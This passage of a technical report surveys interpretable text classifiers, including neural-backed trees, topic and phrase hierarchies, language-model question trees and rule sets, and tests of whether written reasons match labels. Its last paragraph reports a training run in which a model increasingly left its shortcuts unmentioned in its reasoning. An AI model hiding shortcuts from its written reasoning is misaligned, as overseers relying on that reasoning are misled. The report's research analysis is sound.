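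Even when the tree produces the final label, BERT has already done much of the classification. Training shapes BERT's final vector so that a single layer of weights can separate the labels. On another collection of film-review sentences, a tree limited to a depth of 3 had an accuracy of 0.869, compared with 0.867 at a depth of 15. A few thresholds were evidently enough to extract the network's answer from that vector.

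A bigger problem is that a node's label doesn't describe its test. To label a node, the program collects all the documents that pass through it, finds the 100 words most characteristic of them, and displays these as a word cloud. A cloud with "moving" and "engaging" shows what the reviews at that node have in common, but the node's test is whether feature 12 is above 0.2, so deleting "engaging" from a review might not change its path. If a node separated long reviews from short ones, its cloud would still be full of film words. Cao and colleagues also let users restrict the clouds to adjectives, which makes the clouds for reviews look more sensible but doesn't change the tests. A tree with plain-language questions at its nodes would not need these labels.

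Cao and colleagues asked 26 computer-science students and graduates to compare PEACH's explanations with those of LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that are enough to keep the label. The judges saw 75 texts from four collections and chose the explanation they trusted more. They chose PEACH in 85 to 96 per cent of comparisons and largely agreed with each other. But the study included only texts on which PEACH's prediction matched the other method's, so the judges never saw a case where the tree and the network disagreed. Their choices show that the trees are convincing. Researchers could run a more useful test, like the one with unseen animals, by writing new reviews that fit a node's word cloud and counting how many take the expected branch.

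### Topics between the words and the label

In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, Gui and He (2022) build the levels of the explanation into their classifier, HINT. They argue that highlighted words don't show how a classifier gets from a long review with mixed opinions to an overall label, and that people also want to know which topics the reviewer discusses and what the reviewer says about each.

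HINT processes each sentence with two parts of its network. One processes the words in order and learns weights for those that indicate the label, such as "worst". The other learns a fixed number of topics (50 for reviews) without using the label, and gives more weight to words like "actors" and "production". It outputs a probability for each topic in the sentence. A training penalty keeps the two parts from learning the same thing.

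The network then combines the sentences. It measures how similar two sentences are in topic by multiplying their topic probabilities and adding up the products, and it turns these similarities into weights that add up to 1:

new vector for a sentence = weighted sum of the sentences' label vectors, after a further layer of weights and with negative values set to zero

The average of the new vectors represents the whole document, and a final layer turns it into a label. The display shows highlighted words, a topic and a sentiment for each sentence, and a chart of the document's topics.

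In one example, HINT divides a hostile six-sentence film review into four topics, which Yan and colleagues named by hand: "awful movie", "actor performance", "injury" and "inconsistent plot". The "injury" topic contains one sentence, in which the reviewer complains that the heroine gets shot in the chest and then starts to limp. HINT marks this sentence as neutral, but a person would read it as a complaint about careless film-making and group it with the plot. The topic reflects the words "chest" and "limping" rather than the point of the sentence, and the hand-written name makes the grouping look more considered than it is.

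HINT was more accurate than BERT on IMDB reviews (89.1 against 87.6 per cent), Yelp reviews of health services (98.4 against 97.5) and *Guardian* articles (95.4 against 94.3). The lead on IMDB may be due to the set-up, because Yan and colleagues cut the reviews to ten sentences and used their own training and test split. Other studies report 93 to 94 per cent for BERT on IMDB.

Three raters with degrees in computer science scored 100 explanations from 1 to 5. In the table, HAN is an older network that applies attention to words and sentences, and VMASK is a classifier that learns to ignore unimportant words.

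| Criterion | HAN | VMASK | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader can tell the label | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| Fits the prediction | 3.92 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Informative | 3.79 | 3.93 | 4.11 |

HINT scored highest throughout, but by only about 0.2 points over VMASK, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yan and colleagues call the middle row faithfulness, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Deletion tests are better evidence. Removing HINT's 60 most important words lowered its accuracy on IMDB by 4.6 points, while removing VMASK's top 60 lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points. The two classifiers differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the explanations, but the drop does show that HINT relied on the words it ranked highest.

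HINT does more than imitate a classifier, because its topics are part of the computation, but the chart makes them look more decisive than they are. It shows separate groups of sentences, while the network blends all of them. Topic probabilities add up to 1, so the similarity between two sentences is always between 0 and 1. The formula for the weights then lets a sentence on the same topic count at most e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one on an unrelated topic. When Yan and colleagues removed the step that combines sentences by topic, accuracy fell only from 89.1 to 89.0 per cent on IMDB and from 95.4 to 94.9 per cent on the *Guardian* articles, so the labels hardly depend on that step.

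The sentiment shown for each sentence is also a separate calculation. HINT feeds the sentence's own vector into the final layer, which normally receives the average for the whole document. The sentence scores therefore don't add up to the document's score, and counting positive and negative sentences doesn't reproduce the classifier's calculation.

### Scoring phrases as units

In another kind of hierarchy, each node is a piece of the text, so none needs an invented name. In the earlier example, no single weight for "not" could describe both "not good" and "not bad". A phrase hierarchy gives "not good" its own score, in addition to the scores for "not" and "good".

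Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start from the whole text and keep cutting it in two until only single words are left. Their method, HEDGE, makes each cut where the two sides affect each other least. It measures this with an interaction score:

interaction = f(both parts) − f(first part only) − f(second part only) + f(neither part)

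Here f is the classifier's output for the predicted label when padding tokens replace the missing words. HEDGE averages the result over different selections of the remaining text. In the example where the classifier scored "not good" at −2, "good" at +2, and "not" and the empty text at 0, the interaction is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4 for the positive label and +4 for the negative label. Two parts whose effects simply add up have an interaction of 0.

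HEDGE scores a phrase by running the classifier on that phrase alone, then subtracting the highest output for any other label from the output for the predicted label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a negative review, "a waste of good performance". LIME picks out "waste", which doesn't show how the classifier used "good". HEDGE gives its highest score to "waste of good", so the reader can see that the classifier treated "good" as part of a negative phrase.

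The published formula works poorly when a phrase counts against the predicted label, because it cuts where the signed interaction is lowest. If a review is labeled positive despite containing "not good", whose interaction is −4, a program that followed the formula exactly would separate "not" from "good" early on, as if the two words were unrelated.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, avoid this problem by ignoring the sign. They also work in the opposite direction, starting from single words and repeatedly merging the two groups that most affect each other's scores. Most importantly, they allow merges between groups that are not next to each other in the text, reasoning that a transformer's self-attention can connect any two words directly. In one of their examples, a classifier judges whether one sentence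 follows from another, and the important combination is "has a" in one sentence with "available" in the other. A method limited to neighbouring words can't join the two until it has merged nearly everything.

Their deletion tests on BERT support the idea. They removed the top 10 or 20 per cent of words and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability, across two collections and two ways of removing words. The fall was 62.8 percentage points for their method, 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 52.5 for leaving out one word at a time. A version restricted to neighbouring words did better than single-word scores but worse than the unrestricted version. These results are stronger evidence than HEDGE's own deletion tests, in which Chen and colleagues used only the single-word scores at the bottom of the hierarchy, not the phrases.

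Grouping words that aren't adjacent also makes the explanation harder to read. People can take in "waste of good" at a glance, but three words from different sentences take more work. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that unbroken phrases suit people's reading habits.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Measuring the interaction between two phrases takes a lot of computation because it means averaging over every selection of the other phrases in the text. With 20 other phrases, there are more than a million selections. HEDGE considers only two neighbouring phrases, which leaves four. This assumes that words mostly interact with their neighbours, which Ju and colleagues reject. Their method needs roughly as many scores as the square of the number of words, which is about 400 for a 20-word sentence but 53,000 for a 230-word IMDB review. This was feasible only because they used the simplest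 word score, leaving out one part at a time, for every comparison.

In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that existing hierarchical methods are so slow that people may stop using them. Their alternative, HETSG, first finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction, so it doesn't have to check every combination. They report that, on six datasets and three models, HETSG was faster than every method they compared it with and competitive in quality. Speed probably matters more than a small gain in quality to a moderator with a queue of posts.

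Speed can also come from shortcuts that weaken the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, report a method twice as fast as one rival and six times as fast as another. It makes a single comparison between the predictions with and without a word, rather than averaging over many selections of words. If either "wonderful" or "happy" is enough for the label, neither word gets credit. The method also decides which words to join partly by using a component trained to reproduce the grammatical structure of sentences. This probably makes the hierarchies look more natural, but they may then reflect the sentence's grammar more than the classifier's behavior.

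These hierarchies summarize many experiments on the classifier. Their branches are not steps in its computation, because BERT doesn't split a review into phrases and combine their scores. Each phrase score accurately records how the classifier responded to that phrase with the rest of the text missing, though the usual doubts about unnatural inputs apply. In a neural-backed tree, the branches are steps in the computation, but the names given to them are guesses.

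*A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) describes a classifier that first arranges a sentence as a binary tree of phrases and then predicts labels from the vectors at its nodes. The tree is therefore part of the computation, and each node covers a known piece of text. In the basic design, a node's vector contains information only from its own phrase, and a short phrase may not contain enough to predict the right label. An optional module passes information from the whole sentence back down the tree, so the prediction for "good" can depend on a "not" elsewhere in the sentence.

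## Trees and rules written in plain language

When a tree branches on a network's weights or embeddings, people have to guess afterwards what each branch means. A language model can answer questions about a text, so the test at a branch can be an ordinary question, such as "Does the reviewer praise the acting?" In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) built a program that finds such questions and arranges them in a tree, which they call an Agentic Classification Tree.

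### How the program finds a question

The program builds the tree from the top down. At each node it goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a question that gives nothing away about the task: "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?"
2. A language model answers yes or no for every training text at the node, which divides the texts into two groups.
3. The program calculates how mixed the labels are within the two groups.
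4. For each group, the model reads up to 50 texts whose label matches the answer and up to 50 whose label doesn't, and describes what distinguishes them.
5. TextGrad, a tool that improves prompts through written criticism, uses this description and the mixing score to write a new question.
6. After a set number of rounds, usually 10 or 20, the program keeps the question that separated the labels best.

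The program then repeats the search within the yes and no groups. It stops when a group contains only one label or the tree reaches its maximum depth, and the group's most common label becomes the prediction.

The mixing score is Gini impurity, a standard measure for decision trees:

impurity of a group = 1 − (share of positive texts)² − (share of negative texts)²

Gini impurity is the chance that two texts drawn at random from a group have different labels, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. Suppose ten film reviews reach a node, five positive and five negative. Their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50, the maximum for two labels. The model then answers yes to "Does the reviewer praise the film?" for four positive reviews and one negative one, and no for the other five. Each group has four reviews with one label and one with the other, so its impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2²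 = 0.32. The program averages the two impurities, weighted by group size, which also gives 0.32.

Suppose the negative review in the yes group praises only the music. The feedback might include this detail, and the next question might be "Does the reviewer praise the story or the acting?" If the new question moves that review to the no group, the yes group has four positive reviews and an impurity of zero. The no group has one positive and five negative reviews and an impurity of 0.28. The weighted average falls to 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17, so the program chooses the new question.

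Real questions can separate the labels much less well. One collection contains short descriptions of patients with either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis. In Grari and colleagues' example, the opening question had an impurity of 0.495, hardly better than no split. A question about coughing blood, weight loss or high fever lowered it to 0.470, and one about coughing up blood alone lowered it to 0.468. A symmetrical split with that impurity would still put about 37 per cent of patients on the wrong side, so the tree has to get most of its accuracy from later questions.

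The instructions to the model also keep the questions readable. A question may contain at most two uses of "and" or "or", and no vague words such as "might". Each revision must differ clearly from the last, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small changes of wording.

### One path as a rationale

Here is an invented path through a decision tree for the review quoted at the start of this report, "The plot is thin and the middle hour drags, but the two leads are wonderful and I left the cinema happy."

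1. Does the reviewer criticise the plot? Yes.
2. Does the reviewer praise the acting? Yes.
3. Does the reviewer describe enjoying the film overall? Yes.

Label: positive, like 46 of the 50 training reviews that took the same path.

This is a better rationale than highlighting "wonderful" and "happy". It shows that the classifier took the complaint into account, and a reader can compare each answer with the review. It also helps a reader predict how the classifier would treat an edited review. If "happy" became "early", the third answer should change to no, and someone with the whole tree could look up the label at the end of that branch. The writer of a rejected post could dispute a particular answer, which is hard to do with a heat map.

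However, a path is only informative if its questions are easier than the original one. On film reviews, the search could easily arrive at "Does the reviewer like the film?", which would separate the labels very well but explain almost nothing. Step 4 makes this more likely because it treats "yes" as a prediction of the positive class. Grari and colleagues chose this design because the model used feedback about right and wrong predictions better than a comparison between the two branches. A developer who wants an explanation may have to forbid questions that restate the label and accept somewhat lower accuracy.

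### Accuracy, and what depth adds

Grari and colleagues tested the trees on five tasks with two labels each. Most had 600 training texts and 600 test texts. The jailbreak collection contains prompts, some of which try to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and the bank collection contains customer records written out as short texts. The first three columns of figures are average accuracies for four small language models from 2025. The tree of single words is an ordinary decision tree in which each test checks how prominent one word is in the text.

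| Collection | Plain prompt | Prompt with worked examples | Question tree | Tree of single words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 90.3 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| Jailbreak | 84.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Bank customers leaving | 49.8 | 54.1 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| IMDB | 94.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 66.8 | 90.2 |

The question trees scored 4.7 points higher on average than prompts with worked examples, even though the prompts described the task and the tree-building method had to infer it. About four fifths of this lead comes from the tuberculosis and bank collections, where a language model's general knowledge helps little and the training data matter more. The lead also depends on using the larger of the two settings in the main comparison. With the smaller setting, which has fewer levels or fewer rounds of revision, the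 trees average 80.9 per cent and the prompts 80.4.

BERT is more accurate than the trees of questions on four of the five collections, although Grari and colleagues describe the trees as competitive with it. On tuberculosis, BERT leads by more than 17 points, and even the tree of single words does better than the tree of questions. The advantage of questions over single words is clearest on film reviews, because a few single words are a poor guide to an opinion. On these reviews, though, a plain prompt is within a point of the tree of questions.

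Stronger models improve the trees. On tuberculosis, a three-level tree scored 67.2 per cent with GPT-4.1 Nano, 76.2 with Mini and 81.8 with the full GPT-4.1, while the prompts' scores stayed between 61 and 69. Newer models would probably do better still.

More levels don't always help. On a larger set of tuberculosis cases, going from four levels to eight raised one small model's accuracy on the training texts from 73.6 to 81.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on new texts from 72.6 to 71.9 per cent. The extra questions had mostly fitted peculiarities of the training texts. Shallower trees usually take only a few questions to reach an answer. A tuberculosis tree with four levels needed about three questions per patient, and the spam trees with three levels needed only 1.14 per email, so one question settled nearly every case.

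### An earlier, deeper tree

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) also used a language model to write questions and Gini impurity to choose among them. The model first summarised what successful examples had in common, in batches of 250, then proposed up to three questions for each kind of information in the data. The program picked the best question but did not revise it. The trees could have up to 18 levels.

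The task was to predict from founders' profiles which start-ups would reach a value of more than $500 million. Of 9,892 founders, 9.9 per cent had succeeded. When the tree predicted success, it was right 37.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 16.2 per cent for GPT-4o with four labelled examples. The tree identified 27.1 per cent of the successful founders. Across 20 tests, the share of its success predictions that were right ranged from 19.9 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the data used to build and test it.

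Xiong and colleagues, several of whom work for a venture-capital research group, also report that the tree outperformed professional investors. To make the comparison, they rescaled the tree's results to a population in which only 1.9 per cent of founders succeed. The comparison is weak evidence because the tree and the investors didn't choose from the same list.

More usefully, experts can edit the tree, which they could not do with a heat map. They can remove a question or have the program rebuild a branch with advice such as "consider whether the founder worked at a large technology company". After such edits, predictions of success were right 40.8 per cent of the time, but the tree found only 23.4 per cent of the successful founders. The combined score hardly changed (33.4 before and 33.2 after), so the edits mainly made the tree predict success less often.

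### Using the language model only during training

Question trees need a language model to classify each new text, but Aug-Tree, introduced in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), uses one only to build the classifier. It starts like an ordinary decision tree, by finding the phrase that best separates the labels, perhaps "not good". It then asks GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that would make the split worse. The finished test might be whether a review contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull", which anyone can check with a text search.

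These tests make crude mistakes. In one of the film-review collections, the method expanded "good" with words including "solid" and "highly", so a review that calls a film "highly annoying" would pass the test for "good". But a reader can see the cause of the mistake at once, which isn't possible when a language model gives a wrong answer to a question.

Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original ones. Their average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. This shows that the lists are coherent, but the students didn't have to predict or explain any labels.

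Singh and colleagues also built Aug-GAM, which gives each short phrase a fixed score and adds up the scores instead of using a tree. The scores come from BERT's embeddings, but after training the program needs only a table of phrases and their scores. Because "not good" can have its own score, the method avoids some of the problems that a single weight for "not" causes. Aug-GAM's accuracy was 86.9 per cent on SST-2, against 92.4 for BERT, and 81.6 against 87.5 on another collection of film-review sentences. The trees were less accurate than Aug-GAM.

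A developer can also combine the two kinds of classifier. Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM to label the half of the texts on which it was most confident, and BERT to label the rest. Accuracy was only about half a point lower on average than with BERT alone. Half of the texts then had an exact explanation, but these were the easy ones, which people may least need explained.

### The case for a flat set of rules

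A question low in a tree can't be understood by itself. Answering yes to "Does the reviewer mention the music?" may lead to a negative label, but only for reviews that reach that question through particular earlier answers. A reader who saw only that question could conclude that music counts against a film. In a tree with 18 levels, the last question depends on up to 17 earlier answers, and changing a question near the top can change the meaning of everything below it.

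Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, argue that a rule far down an ordered list is really a long rule, because it applies only if none of the earlier rules did. They prefer an unordered set of rules. Each rule states in full when it applies, and a language model checks it separately. If no rule applies, the text gets a default label.

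Their program starts with no rules and learns from two kinds of error. If a rule applies where it shouldn't, a language model adds exceptions to it. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the model writes a new rule. The program keeps every version of each rule in a pool and looks for a combination of at most eight rules that works well on a separate set of texts, with a small penalty for each extra rule. Since the rules don't depend on each other, the program can store the model's result for each one and test new combinations without running the model again.

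The three main tasks were to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement, to predict from a paper's reviews whether a conference accepted it, and to predict whether a discharged patient would return to hospital. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Classifier | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmissions |
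|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Optimised prompt without separate rules | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
| Rule set | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Small model trained on labels | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |
| Small model trained with help from the rules | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.652 |

The rule sets match or beat the optimised prompt, but a small model trained on labels alone does better than the rules on all three tasks. The comparison also leaves out trees, so it doesn't show whether flat rules are more or less accurate than a tree.

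There are few learned rules (five for contracts, two for paper reviews and four for readmissions), but they are long. One predicts readmission for patients who leave hospital with unstable or intensively treated cancer or transplant disease. It has five exceptions, including stable cancer on maintenance treatment, and four worked examples. Another rule, titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", predicts that a paper will be rejected, although the title describes the cases in which the rule should not apply. An exception works much like a further question in a tree, so the rules still contain some of a tree's hierarchy.

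A flat rule set is also less convenient than a tree when no rule applies. A tree gives every text a path with a reason at each step. A rule set gives a text the default label because none of the rules applied, and a reader who wants to check this has to go through every rule and its exceptions.

We don't yet know whether people find flat rules easier, because Zhou and colleagues ran no study with readers. They had other models grade the written explanations against reference evidence. Human annotators had marked that evidence only for the contracts. The grades were not always consistent. When the small model was trained on readmissions, one grader's score for the explanations rose from 3.65 to 4.29 out of 5, but a measure of how well the evidence supported each sentence fell from 0.178 to 0.057. A better test would present the same conditions as a tree and as a flat set, then measure how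 accurately people predict the labels with each.

Another problem is that the rulebook describes a different classifier from the most accurate version, which is a small model that never sees the rules when it classifies a new text. Zhou and colleagues had a large model apply the rules to the training texts and write down its reasoning. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning that led to correct labels, then trained it further by rewarding correct labels. Its labels matched those produced by the rules for 84.6 per cent of the contract questions, 89.5 per cent of the papers and 87.1 per cent of the patients. Where the labels differed, the small model corrected about twice as many errors as it introduced, so departing from the rules made it more accurate, but an auditor's approval of the rulebook would not cover those decisions.

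### What a question leaves unexplained

A question tree assigns the label itself, so the path through the tree shows exactly how the text got its label. But a language model answers the questions, and the tree doesn't explain how the model reached its answers.

When the model answers yes to "Does the reviewer praise the acting?", it may have found such praise, or it may tend to say yes whenever a review is enthusiastic. Training doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the program keeps a question if the answers separate the labels, whether or not the answers are correct. A model that said yes for every enthusiastic review would even get a lower impurity than one that answered the question correctly. The tree would then appear to branch on praise for the acting when it actually branched on general enthusiasm, just as the "vehicle" branch of an image tree turned out to respond to water.

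Small errors also add up along a path. If a careful person would agree with each answer 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, they would agree with every answer on about 86 per cent of paths with three questions (0.95³) and 40 per cent of paths with 18. This is a stronger objection to deep trees than the time they take to read.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that similar questions worded differently can get different answers, and that the model may invent an answer when a profile lacks the information. Grari and colleagues also warn about inconsistent and invented answers. As evidence of readability, they report the length of the questions and paths, and a comparison in which five of the seven symptoms that the trees linked to tuberculosis also appeared in medical sources. These results suggest that the questions are clear and sensible, but they don't measure whether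 the model answered them correctly.

People can measure this fairly easily by answering the same questions for a sample of texts and counting how often they agree with the model. They can also edit a text so that only one answer should change, for example by removing the praise for the acting from a positive review. If that answer stays the same, the path fails the agreement condition, because it wrongly predicted the effect of the edit. Rewording a question without changing its meaning would show how much the answers depend on phrasing.

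### Written reasons without a tree

A language model can also write out its reasons, but its label need not follow from them. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik tested this in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (March 2025), using tasks with known decision rules. In one task, the rule was to multiply eight numbers by eight fixed weights, add the products and choose label 1 if the sum was above zero. They trained each model on 2,000 inputs to give only the answer on one command and the full calculation on another, then tested it on 200 new inputs. The model produced the answer and the explanation separately, without access to one while generating the other.

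In a second version, the model first wrote short notes containing the main intermediate results, then used the notes for both the answer and the explanation. The table gives percentages for three of the five models.

| Model | Answer correct | Explanation reaches correct label | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no notes | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, with notes | 89.0 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
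| Mistral 7B, no notes | 55.5 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, with notes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4, no notes | 47.0 | 100 | 47.0 |
| Phi-4, with notes | 94.5 | 94.0 | 99.5 |

Without notes, the calculations in the explanations were almost all correct, but the answers were often no better than guesses. Phi-4 explained every case correctly but answered fewer than half of them correctly. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have trusted an explanation that had nothing to do with how the model answered.

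When the models wrote notes, their explanations and answers nearly always agreed. Llama's explanations became less accurate, but readers could learn more about its answers from them, because the explanation was now usually wrong when the answer was wrong. The notes also made the answers much more accurate, since the models no longer had to do the whole calculation before writing a single label.

Agreement still does not prove that the reasons caused the label. Another of Cahlik and colleagues' tasks uses an invented decision tree for mortgage applications. In their example, the notes "1,0,0,0,1" stand for four comparisons and the outcome. The explanation turns these into sentences: the loan is more than 79 per cent of the property's value, the income is below $110,000, the applicant is 34 or younger, and debt payments take up no more than 40 per cent of income, so the bank issues the mortgage.

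Cahlik and colleagues observe that models often copy decisions from the notes. The last digit already contains the outcome, so the answer and the explanation could agree perfectly even if the first four digits had no influence on the outcome. A tester could check this by changing one of those four digits before the model writes the outcome and seeing whether the outcome changes as the decision tree requires. In a question tree, an ordinary program looks up the label from the answers, so the answers are known to determine the label.

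Written reasons can also become less complete during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A shortcut can also be hidden in a question tree, but only inside one of the tree's answers, where a person who has the text can look for it.
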